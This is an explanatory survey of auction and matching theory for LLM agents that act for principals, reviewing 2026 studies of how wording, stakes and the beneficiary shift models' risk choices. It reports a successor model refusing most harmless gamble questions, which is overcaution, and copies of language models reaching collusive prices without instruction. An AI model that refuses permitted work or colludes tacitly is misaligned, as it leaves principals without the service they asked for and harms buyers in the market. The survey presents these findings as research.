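# Designing auctions, markets and negotiation rules for imperfectly rational AI agents

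## What mechanisms promise and what they assume

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules, called mechanisms, for auctions, matching procedures and negotiations so that people who pursue their own interests still bring about a good result. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, described a mechanism in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages to one another or to a central office, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007*, 2007). A message can be a bid, a ranking of schools or an offer to sell. The outcome determines who gets what, and who pays if money changes hands.

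Rules matter because participants know things that the designer does not, above all what an outcome is worth to them. A bidder has a private value when what the item is worth to them does not depend on how other bidders value it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a Nobel laureate. The value of most goods has both a private and a common part. A house, for example, is worth something to live in and something to resell, and the resale part is common to all bidders. The simplest guarantees concern purely private values.

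Bidders have long had software to help them. A proxy-bidding program takes its user's maximum price and raises the bid in standard steps. An LLM agent has much more latitude. It is a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text, and it takes actions in a market, usually on someone's behalf. The person or firm for whom it acts is its principal. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, take this vocabulary from the economist Stephen Ross, who in 1973 described agency as one party acting for another in some domain of decisions. (Contract theorists often use "principal" for whoever writes the rules. Here it always means the agent's client.)

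Economists predict the result of a mechanism by looking for an equilibrium, in which each participant's message maximises their expected payoff given everyone else's messages. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences illustrates this with a piano. Erika owns it, Peter might buy it, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. They name prices simultaneously, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Erika does better by asking somewhat more than her value, and Peter by offering somewhat less, so they miss some trades that honest prices would have produced. If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each price is a linear function of the person's value, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 0.25. This captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%.

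### Two auctions

Erika and Peter each have to guess what the other will do. A strategy-proof mechanism removes the need to guess, because reporting one's true value or preferences is a best choice whatever the others do. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

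Take a bidder to whom the item is worth 30.

| Her bid | Highest rival bid is 20 | Highest rival bid is 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | loses; gain 0 | loses; gain 0 |
| 25 | wins, pays 20; gain 10 | loses; gain 0 |
| 30 | wins, pays 20; gain 10 | loses; gain 0 |
| 33 | wins, pays 20; gain 10 | loses; gain 0 |
| 40 | wins, pays 20; gain 10 | wins, pays 35; loss of 5 |

If her rival bids 20, her honest bid of 30 earns her 10. Any other bid above 20 earns the same, because she still wins and pays 20, while a bid below 20 loses and earns nothing. If her rival bids 35, her honest bid loses and earns nothing. A lower bid would also lose, and a higher one would change nothing unless it passed 35, in which case she would pay 35 for something worth 30 to her.

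Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. She wants to win exactly when the highest rival bid is below 30, and bidding 30 achieves that whatever her rivals bid. William Vickrey published this argument in 1961. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom credit him with the first serious attempt by an economist to analyse the details of market rules, and add that the profession largely ignored it for a decade.

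The same reasoning shows that the cost of a mistake is limited. If she bids 25, the error matters only when the highest rival bid falls between 25 and 30, and then she forgoes a gain of at most 5. If she bids 35, it matters only when that bid falls between 30 and 35, and she loses at most 5. With private values, a bidding error therefore never costs more than the size of the error, although that can be large if, for example, a program enters 300 instead of 30.

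In a first-price auction the highest bidder also wins but pays her own bid. Bidding her full value of 30 now guarantees a gain of zero, so she has to bid less, and how much less depends on what she believes about rival bids. If she thinks the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40, a bid of *b* has an expected gain of (30 − *b*) × *b*/40, which is greatest at 15. If she thinks the range is 20 to 40, the expected gain is (30 − *b*) × (*b* − 20)/20, and her best bid is 25. The item and her value for it are the same in both cases, so the difference of 10 between the bids comes entirely from her beliefs about the other bidders.

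Vickrey assumed that bidders have independent private values drawn from one distribution and care only about their average gain. Under these assumptions, the two formats both give the item to the bidder who values it most and raise the same revenue on average, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020). But for the first-price auction, this result also assumes that everyone has found the equilibrium, so a designer who doubts the bidders' reasoning has little reason to rely on it.

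### Deferred acceptance

Many allocations, such as those of school places or hospital training posts, involve no prices. In *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, a reprint of their 1962 paper, Gale and Shapley (2013) sought a stable assignment, in which no applicant and college would both prefer each other to what they got. Their procedure, deferred acceptance, has three steps.

1. Every applicant applies to her first choice. Each college provisionally holds the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest.
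2. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice. Each college compares the newcomers with those it already holds, keeps the best, and rejects the others, including anyone it held before.
3. When nobody has a further application to make, the provisional places become final.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012) describes four medical students applying to four departments, each with one post. Students 1, 2 and 3 apply to surgery, and student 4 applies to dermatology. Surgery keeps student 3. Student 1 then applies to oncology and student 2 to dermatology. Dermatology prefers student 2 to student 4, so it rejects student 4, who then applies to paediatrics. Paediatrics has a free post, and the process stops.

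Student 1 lost nothing by trying surgery first. Oncology considered her in the second round exactly as it would have in the first, because no place was final yet. If first-round acceptances had been binding, she might have lost the oncology post by trying surgery first, so she would have had a reason to rank oncology first. Lester Dubins and David Freedman in 1981, and Alvin Roth in 1982, proved that under deferred acceptance, ranking truthfully is a dominant strategy for the side that applies. According to *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (Roth, 2007), the first algorithm proposed for matching American doctors to hospitals made honest ranking risky for students, and the organisers replaced it just before the 1952 match.

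The guarantee covers only the applying side. If the departments make the offers in the same example, student 4 ends up at oncology, her third choice. If she falsely ranks surgery above oncology, she sets off a chain of rejections that brings her an offer from paediatrics, her second choice. Roth also proved that no mechanism that always yields a stable matching can make honesty a dominant strategy for everyone. An agent therefore can't gain by lying about its ranking when its own side applies, but it can get a worse match by being honest when the other side makes the offers, and the two versions can look much alike in a prompt.

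### The revelation principle

Designers could in principle choose among endless kinds of rules, but the revelation principle narrows the search. For any mechanism, and any equilibrium in which each participant's message depends on their own private information, there is a simpler mechanism in which participants report that information directly to a centre. Honest reporting is an equilibrium of the simpler mechanism and produces the same outcome.

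A designer can build the bidders' strategy into the rules. In a first-price auction between two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 40, each bids half her value in equilibrium. A centre could instead ask the bidders for their values and bid half of each reported value on their behalf. A bidder with value 30 then has no reason to misreport it if her rival is honest, because the centre already bids the 15 she would have chosen.

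Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite used this tool in 1983 to prove that the piano problem has no complete solution, because no negotiation rule secures every worthwhile trade when both sides are free to walk away and no outsider subsidises the deal. This matters when judging bargaining between LLM agents, since private information would cause some missed deals even between perfect reasoners.

Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, points out that the principle guarantees that an honest equilibrium exists but leaves open whether there are others, possibly worse. The principle also treats two mechanisms as interchangeable when their equilibria have the same outcomes. The analysis therefore leaves out the wording of the rules, the layout of the form and the order of the questions, which is a serious omission when participants respond to those details.

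### Three assumptions about the participants

In standard notation, participant *i* has private information θᵢ, the others report θ₋ᵢ, the rule *F* turns the reports into an outcome, and *u*ᵢ is the participant's payoff. A mechanism is strategy-proof if

*u*ᵢ(*F*(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*F*(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)

for every participant, every true θᵢ, every false report θ′ᵢ and every combination of reports from the others. Much of what the theory takes for granted about participants is visible in this one line.

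The theory assumes that preferences do not depend on description, since an agent's type θᵢ stays the same however the problem is worded. An LLM agent might value the same item at 30 under one wording and 24 under another, and later experiments measure such effects of framing and stake size. Strategy-proofness does not prevent this, because both bids honestly report the value that the agent's choices imply at that moment. If the item is worth 30 to the principal and the highest rival bid is 26, the agent loses the item under the second wording, which costs the principal 4.

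The inequality also has to hold in every contingency, and a participant benefits only by acting as though it does. To work this out, a participant has to fix the rivals' bids, compare its own options, and repeat the comparison for other bids. An LLM agent might instead fail to separate the chance of winning from the price paid, and bid below its value as if it were in a first-price auction. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B all bid below value on average in sealed second-price auctions. The study used these older models because they still make enough errors to study, so the finding shows that the failure can happen but is weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. Obvious strategy-proofness, a stricter property, is meant for participants who cannot reason through contingencies in this way.

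People break this assumption too. Human subjects tend to overbid in second-price auctions, and some applicants in the American residency match submit rankings that hurt them. In comparable matching experiments, Hoshino and colleagues found that LLM agents were truthful considerably more often than human subjects, so people are not always more rational than LLM agents.

The inequality changes one report at a time and holds the others fixed, which makes sense if participants decide independently. LLM agents might break this assumption because a thousand principals can use the same model, whose copies make the same mistake or the same clever move at the same moment without agreeing to. Novikov cites experiments in which language models that set prices arrived at levels above the competitive one without any instruction to collude, and notes that classical definitions of resistance to coalitions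 do not cover such behaviour.

### What "safe" means

Roth writes that a marketplace should "make it safe for participants to act effectively on their preferences". This assumes that participants know their preferences and can act on them. With LLM agents, neither is certain, and "safe" has to cover four things.

A mechanism can promise to limit a principal's loss when its agent errs, or to keep the overall outcome close to the intended one despite errors. An error can harm the principal and the overall outcome by different amounts. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction have values of 30 and 28, and the stronger bidder's agent mistakenly bids 25. Its principal forgoes a gain of 2, and welfare, the total value that participants get from the outcome, falls from 30 to 28. In a first-price auction, if an agent bids 29 where 15 would have won, the item still goes to the right bidder and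 welfare is unchanged, but the principal pays the seller 14 more than necessary.

A safe mechanism also resists exploitation by other participants. Suppose an agent in a second-price auction bids its limit of 30, and the next-highest bid is 20. If the seller knows that limit and submits a fake bid of 29, the agent pays 29 instead of 20, even though it bid perfectly. Finally, a safe mechanism must resist collusion, whether the agents agree to collude or come to do so without an agreement.

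No mechanism delivers all of this. Suppose one bidder values an item at 30 and another values it at 28. If the first bidder is an agent whose principal caps its bids at 25, the cap prevents a disastrous bid of 300 but also loses the item to the second bidder. The second-price rule spares bidders from guessing about rivals, but it also makes a cartel easy to hold together. If the second bidder agrees to stay out, the first bids 30 as usual and pays nothing, provided there is no reserve price. The second bidder cannot gain by cheating, since it would have to pay 30 for an item it values at 28. In a first-price auction, the first bidder must bid low to profit from the deal, say 1, and the second can then take the item for 2.

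Deferred acceptance has a similar weak point. In Roth's example, one of three applicants will get his last choice whatever he does. If he applies only to that choice, he loses nothing and the other two move up to their first choices, so a small payment from them would make all three better off.

Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li, whose work Novikov summarises, call an auction credible if the organiser cannot profit by breaking the rules in ways that bidders would not detect. They proved that no revenue-maximising auction can be credible, strategy-proof and static (everyone bids once) at the same time. Joseph Halpern's *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) considers equilibria that withstand both coalitions of up to *k* players and up to *t* players who act in unexpected ways. An ordinary Nash equilibrium has *k* = 1 and *t* = 0. For any other combination, such an equilibrium is not generally guaranteed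 to exist.

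## How wording and stakes change the choices of language models

Strategy-proofness is defined by comparing a participant's payoffs under fixed preferences. It is easiest to see whether a language model has fixed preferences when it chooses alone, because it doesn't have to guess what rivals will do. Experimenters offer the model a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, then change the wording, the size of the amounts or the person who benefits to see whether its choice changes.

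### A ladder of sure amounts

Suppose a gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing with equal chances, so its expected value is 10 tokens. The experimenter offers a sure 5 tokens instead, then 6, and so on up to 15. Most decision-makers gamble when the sure amount is low and take the sure amount when it is high. The amount at which they switch is their certainty equivalent, which they value as much as the gamble. Someone who switches at 8 tokens gives up 2 tokens of expected value for certainty, a risk premium of 20%. A risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average payoff, switches at 10.

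Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, used ladders like this in a November 2026 study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They asked each question 50 times, since a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. They usually presented each rung as a separate decision, so that the range of amounts would give no hint. If *x* is the sure amount, they fitted the curve

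Pr(model takes *x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁*x*))

and read off the amount at which it crosses one half, which is −β₀/β₁. A model that always gambles against 9 tokens and always accepts 10 gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, so on the token ladder 9.5 counts as risk-neutral.

A low certainty equivalent can mean that the model avoids risk, or that it values each extra token less than the one before. The ladder does not separate the two, but their combined effect is what matters for an agent that has to turn an uncertain prospect into a bid.

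### Larger stakes

To test sensitivity to stakes, Mikaelson's team switched from tokens to dollars and used gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value. For example, a gamble with an expected value of $1,000 paid $500 or $1,500, and the 41 sure amounts rose from $500 to $1,500 in steps of $25. The prompt stated the expected value.

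| Model | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0 | about 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| Qwen3 8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

At the top of the range, the gamble pays $5 million or $15 million, and Sonnet 5 would settle for about $7.6 million instead. An agent that was equally cautious in a second-price auction would bid about $7.6 million for a contract that will turn out to be worth either $5 million or $15 million. If the best rival bid were $9 million, the agent would lose, and a principal who cares about the average would miss an expected gain of $1 million.

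Growing caution can be reasonable. People also become more cautious as stakes rise, and many principals would want an agent to be careful with $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may reproduce this human pattern from their training data, or that later training in safe behaviour makes them more careful when more is at stake. They do not know which explanation is right, or why the two smaller open models behave differently. Firms tend to test an agent on small sums first, so the owner of a large fund who ran a trial with $1,000 would get the wrong idea of how the same model will handle the whole fund.

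In another part of the study, which used bare numerical gambles with expected values of only 4 to 200, the newer GPT, Sonnet and Gemini models stayed close to risk-neutral throughout, while Llama 4 became more cautious as the amounts grew. Sonnet 5 did not show the 10% premium it had at $10 in the earlier test, so the two tests must differ in something besides the stakes. The safest reading is that caution rose with stakes for four leading models under one prompt, and the exact percentages may not hold under another.

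Larger stakes can also make a model's choices contradict one another. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 points to divide between two assets, each with a 50% chance of being the one that pays. They repeated this for 25 rounds and varied how many dollars a point earned in each asset.

Suppose that in one round a point earns $1 in asset A and $0.50 in asset B, and a model puts 20 points into A and 80 into B, so it receives $20 if A pays and $40 if B pays. In another round the returns are swapped, and the model puts 80 points into A and 20 into B, for $40 if A pays and $20 if B pays. In each round it could have obtained the other round's result with 80 points and had 20 left over. It therefore chose each result over the other when the other took fewer points, and no fixed preference for more money can produce both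 choices.

Economists score such data with the critical cost efficiency index, which Sydney Afriat devised. It measures how far the budgets must shrink before every contradiction disappears. In the example, shrinking them from 100 points to 80 is enough, so the index is 0.80. An index of 1 means the choices contain no contradictions.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both had an average consistency score of 1.000. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.953 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.980, while average scores for people in comparable experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the returns by 10, 100 and 1,000, Qwen's score fell to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802. They report this decline only for Qwen, a small model from before 2026, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. But it shows that a model can look consistent at one scale and much less so at another. Putting all 25 decisions in a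 single prompt lowered Qwen's score to 0.739 and Llama's to 0.841, but hardly changed the scores of the two larger models.

A program can also get a perfect score of 1.000 without looking at the returns. If it puts 50 points into each asset every time, its choices are always consistent with each other. The index can show that some set of preferences fits the choices, but those may not be the principal's preferences.

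### Choosing for somebody else

An agent's instructions usually mention that it acts for someone. Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether this matters by asking nine models to play for tokens on behalf of themselves, a human or another AI system. In the last two cases, the model had to estimate what the beneficiary would prefer. Five of the nine models gave different answers depending on the beneficiary.

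| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

The figures are certainty equivalents in tokens, with 9.5 as the neutral point. All five models were most cautious when choosing for the human. Kimi K3 and Opus 5 gave up about a fifth of the gamble's expected value in that case. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B stayed close to neutral no matter whom they were choosing for.

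The experimenters then attached consequences to the tokens. For a human, each token became worth $10. For an AI system, more tokens meant more computing power or stronger steering towards helpful behaviour. Of the 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were towards the sure amount. The biggest change in circumstances, from a model's own tokens with no consequence to a person's tokens with money attached, made Kimi K3 switch 1.42 tokens earlier, Opus 5 1.20 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 1.06. GPT-5.6 Sol's switching point did not change.

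Either response can harm the principal. A model that assumes people are cautious will serve a cautious principal well but lose money for a risk-neutral one. GPT-5.6 Sol has the opposite problem, because it ignores who benefits and would gamble with a pensioner's savings as readily as with a trading firm's. In both cases, the model decides how much risk to take because the principal hasn't said. An experiment in which a model plays for itself is therefore a poor guide to how it will act as someone's agent.

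### Rewording the same gamble

The same researchers measured sensitivity to wording in general by rewriting the prompt for the gamble on 20 tokens in 37 ways, for example as legal prose, as a game show or as a table. In another 31 versions they added a sentence, saying for example that the user's poker group would see the answer, or that it was a Tuesday. They also swapped the order of the options, changed the answer format, and showed the sure amounts together or one at a time.

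Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 barely reacted. None of their certainty equivalents moved by more than 0.2 tokens on any of these dimensions, although the figures for the rewritten prompts and added sentences leave out the most variable fifth of the results. Claude Opus 5 moved by 0.86 tokens across the rewritten prompts, 0.91 across the added sentences, 0.95 when the options changed places, and 1.46 when the sure amounts appeared together instead of separately. (The authors' text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but their table reports spreads, so its larger numbers mean that it was the least stable.)

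OpenAI's full-size models have become steadier and closer to risk-neutral over time. GPT-4.1 had an average certainty equivalent of 7.57, compared with 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. This is probably because newer models calculate the expected value and act on it, rather than making a judgment that could change with the wording. The older models were closer to risk-neutral when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure amounts at once, which fits this explanation.

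However, the older models usually calculated the expected value correctly and then chose based on the story instead. The researchers had two other language models read the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices in which a model passed up the higher expected value. In 11 of the 14 models studied, at least 93% of these answers stated an expected value, and it was rarely wrong. Among GPT models' answers at or near the higher expected value, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Written reasoning does not reliably show what drives a model's choice, but the choices changed in the same direction.

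This kind of steadiness has a drawback, because the details of the story may matter to the principal. In one scenario, a teachers' pension fund could choose a sure return or a fifty-fifty chance of a high or a low one. Opus 5 calculated that the risky option had the higher expected return but rejected it because a shortfall would hurt retired teachers who could not make up the loss. A human trustee might well say the same. This was the only scenario in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash became strongly risk-averse.

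Models that departed from expected value chose more consistently across rewordings when the scenario stated what a bad result would cause. Rewording moved the switching point by 1 to 6% of the ladder when the text said that a low outcome would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, and by 15 to 24% when the low outcome was just a smaller number, such as less revenue. People who write instructions for an agent can apparently make its choices somewhat more stable by stating the consequences of bad outcomes.

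### Gains and losses

The best-known test of wording describes the same outcomes as either gains or losses. People tend to choose a programme more often when it is described as certain to save 200 of 600 people than when it is described as certain to let 400 of them die. Three studies from 2026 tested gain and loss wording on language models, and their results seem at first to disagree.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between pairs of gambles and compared their answers with those of 360 people and of a calculator that always picks the higher expected payoff. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose almost like the calculator, with correlations of 0.86 to 1, and their choices hardly changed with gain and loss wording or the order of the options. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1,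 Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations with the calculator below 0.5, and both wording and order strongly affected their choices. Pairs of open models with and without training in mathematical reasoning fell into different groups, which suggests that this training is the main cause.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found very large effects of wording in 11,519 choices. Each scenario put $600,000 or 600 people, pieces of equipment or hectares of forest at risk. The models chose between a safe option that saved a third for certain and a gamble that saved everything or nothing. The chance of saving everything was one in three in half of the scenarios and between 10% and 50% in the others. Before choosing, a model could open up to four information cards about the options. The table shows how many percentage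 points the share of safe choices fell when the wording changed from gains to losses.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |

More information seems to help most of the models, but the improvement is hard to interpret. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so they may have pushed models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the remaining gap came from one sentence, "400 people will die for certain", which resembles a famous textbook problem. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased their scenarios, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, so a result from a single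 vignette is weak evidence.

These findings fit the first study, since all six models answered directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had its thinking step switched off, and the others were older conversational models.

The third study fits less well with the idea that reasoning removes the problem. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims. Each decision had two versions that gave the same odds in different words, such as a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of not succeeding. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. Their answers differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which belongs to the steady group in Ge's experiment, changed its answer in 32.6% of cases.

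The difference probably lies in the questions, because wording can sway a choice when calculation gives no answer. Ge's team used pairs in which one gamble had the higher expected payoff, so a model can calculate an answer and stick to it. Their loss versions also turned the payoffs into losses, and they counted a model as consistent if its choice flipped accordingly, as it would if the model were calculating expected payoffs. Arithmetic cannot settle whether a 60% chance of success justifies an operation or a lawsuit, because the answer depends on how much the person values success, which the prompts mostly left open. Nor can it settle the one-in-three gambles on 600 lives, where both options save 200 people on average.

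The range of permitted answers also affects which changes a test can detect. Of the changes that Zhang and colleagues recorded, 98.1% were into or out of "uncertain", and the advice switched directly between yes and no in only 0.63% of all cases. A test with two options would have hidden many of these smaller shifts. Such shifts can still be costly for a trading agent, since an agent that becomes uncertain may fail to bid.

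Many valuations in markets are of this open kind. An agent that knows its principal values an item at $30 can use that figure in its calculations. Reasoning ability may protect an agent less when it has no such figure and must judge what a used car or a consultancy contract is worth to its principal.

One form of the problem has a simple remedy, which is to state both the chance of success and the chance of failure. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational prompts, this reduced the share of cases in which wording changed the answer from 34.2% to 6.7%. That is about as low as it can go, because the models changed their answers in 7.1% of cases even when the same prompt was repeated exactly. Telling the models to look past the wording reduced the share only to 22.8%. A marketplace that writes its own descriptions can put both probabilities in every listing, though this makes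 the advice more consistent, not necessarily better.

Markets often supply past results instead of stated odds, which also changes models' choices. When Ge and colleagues replaced the description of a gamble with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, every leading model's choices became less like those of a payoff maximiser. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and large for the conversational models. Some of it may be reasonable, since a short history may not match the true odds. In the paper's example, a gamble with a 70% chance of $100 pays out in 15 of 20 trials, or 75%.

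### Stories and payoff tables

Wording also affects choices in games, even when a model makes a single decision and never sees what the other player does. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 stories about dangerous situations, structured as simple two-player games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated. In one story, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons.

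The stories described the outcomes in words, for instance as a player's best or worst case. Adding the payoffs as numbers made the models more self-interested. Across 14 models, equilibrium play in the prisoner's dilemma and the related game of Chicken rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points, while choices that maximised total welfare fell by 10.6. Welfare-maximising choices fell by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, hardly changed in Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and rose in Grok 4.1 Fast. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium action in about 91% of 490 prisoner's dilemmas.

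The stories already conveyed the ranking of outcomes, which is enough to make defection the better reply in a prisoner's dilemma, although numbers do add some information. A purely self-interested player would have defected in every version, so something else in the stories must have affected the models' choices. Whether this is welcome depends on the setting. Standard auction theory predicts the behaviour of self-interested bidders, and a seller does not want bidders to cooperate with one another. A designer who tests agents on payoff tables and then runs the market through emails and chat may find that they behave differently than the test led her to expect.

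The size of the numbers also affects choices in games. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had two copies of each of five commercial models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against each other, and multiplied every penalty by a factor between 0.01 and 1,000. This scaling doesn't change the structure of the game, but cooperation rates changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more after being told that they were selfish than after being told that they were cooperative. These results do not isolate a model's preferences, because the two copies influence each other over ten rounds. But risk attitude is unlikely to explain the results, because defection gives the lower penalty in each round at every scale.

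### Are agents already rational enough?

In the more favourable results in this literature, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost never contradict themselves when they divide a budget, reasoning models pick the gamble with the higher expected payoff, and GPT-5.6 Sol gives the same answer whether the prompt is worded like a contract or a children's game. If training makes agents this close to utility maximisers, standard theory should describe them at least as well as it describes people, and designers can keep their existing rules.

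These tests mostly hold the stakes fixed. No kind of rewording shifted Gemini 3.8 Flash's choices by more than 0.004 tokens, but its risk premium tripled when the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million. Even after thorough tests on a ten-token gamble, a designer would know almost nothing about how the model treats large sums.

A utility maximiser may also become more cautious as stakes rise, and this explains the choices of GPT-5.6 Sol reasonably well. A person with $6 million whose utility is the logarithm of her total wealth would give up about 8% of the expected value of the $10 million gamble to avoid the risk, and almost nothing at $10, as the model did. The explanation fits Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash badly. With the same kind of utility, their 5% premium at $10 implies a total wealth of about $15. Someone that poor would demand a premium of about 13% at $1,000 and hardly any more at higher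 stakes, but both models' premiums kept rising towards 15% at $10 million. A more elaborate utility function might fit, but it would still describe the model, since nothing in the prompt tied it to a principal's wealth or wishes.

How much an agent's attitude to risk matters depends on the mechanism. In a second-price auction for an item of known value, the best bid is that value, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. In a first-price auction, attitude to risk changes the best bid, because a higher bid raises the chance of winning but reduces the gain. If the item's value is uncertain, attitude to risk changes the best bid in both auctions. The convenient view is therefore most plausible for reasoning models that know what an item is worth to their principal and face a problem with a computable answer. In other conditions, the current evidence is against it.

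That evidence is limited because the money was hypothetical, and people are often more cautious when they stand to receive real sums. The stakes, beneficiary and rewording experiments used only even odds, so they don't show how models would treat a 1% chance of a ruinous loss, which may matter more for safety than any of the gambles tested. The single-agent choices also involved no opponents, whose behaviour an agent in a market has to predict. A model could therefore misjudge its rivals even if its choices between lotteries were perfectly consistent. It could also bid correctly despite odd lottery choices if the rules made the right bid obvious.

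Newer models may not continue the trend towards neutrality. Llama 4 and GLM-5.2 were more cautious than their predecessors on plain numerical gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, but excluded it from their analysis because it often refused to answer. It declined every question about tokens for itself and 69% of those about tokens for a human. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

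## Theory: participants with unstable or non-standard preferences

Like LLM agents, people respond to wording and make mistakes, and economists have spent decades adapting mechanism design to this behaviour. Their field, behavioural mechanism design, offers several models that might suit LLM agents. The mildest changes the standard participant only by giving up the fixed attitude to risk, while the most drastic lets some participants do anything at all.

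### Stakes and bids: an illustration

GPT-5.6 Sol's risk premium rose from about 0% to about 8% as the stakes grew from $10 to $10 million. Standard auction theory can be used to calculate how such a change would affect bids, but the result is only an illustration, since no auction experiment appears to have tested it with LLM agents.

Suppose *n* bidders have independent values, each equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum. Winning with a gain of *x* gives a bidder utility *x*^(1−*r*), where *r* is below 1 and measures aversion to risk. If every rival bids the same share of its value, a bid of *b* beats one rival with a probability proportional to *b*, and all of them with a probability proportional to *b*^(*n*−1). A bidder with value *v* therefore maximises

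(*v* − *b*)^(1−*r*) × *b*^(*n*−1)

and the best bid is *b* = (*n* − 1)*v*/(*n* − *r*). This is itself a fixed share of *v*, so when everyone bids this way nobody has a reason to change.

The gambles in that experiment paid half or one and a half times their expected value. A premium of 8% on them implies an *r* of about 0.6, because the average of 0.5^0.4 and 1.5^0.4 equals 0.92^0.4.

| Risk premium | *r* | First-price bid, 2 bidders | First-price bid, 5 bidders | First-price bid, 10 bidders | Second-price bid |
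|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.50*v* | 0.80*v* | 0.90*v* | *v* |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.62*v* | 0.87*v* | 0.94*v* | *v* |
| 8% | 0.60 | 0.71*v* | 0.91*v* | 0.96*v* | *v* |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.80*v* | 0.94*v* | 0.97*v* | *v* |

In a first-price auction, a cautious bidder bids more, giving up some profit to lower the risk of losing the item. With two bidders, an agent that bids half its value when little is at stake would bid 71% of it when the stakes are very high. The seller's average revenue, as a share of the bidders' values, would then be 43% higher than with risk-neutral bidders. In a second-price auction where bidders know their own values, caution would change neither the bids nor the revenue. Caution matters less in first-price auctions with more bidders, because competition already pushes bids close to full value.

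If all the bidders use the same agent, the item still goes to whoever values it most, and only the principals lose. If they use different agents, the item can also go to someone who values it less. Suppose a neutral agent values the item at 30, an agent with *r* = 0.6 values it at 28, and each bids as though its rival shared its own attitude. They bid 15 and 20, so the bidder with the lower value wins.

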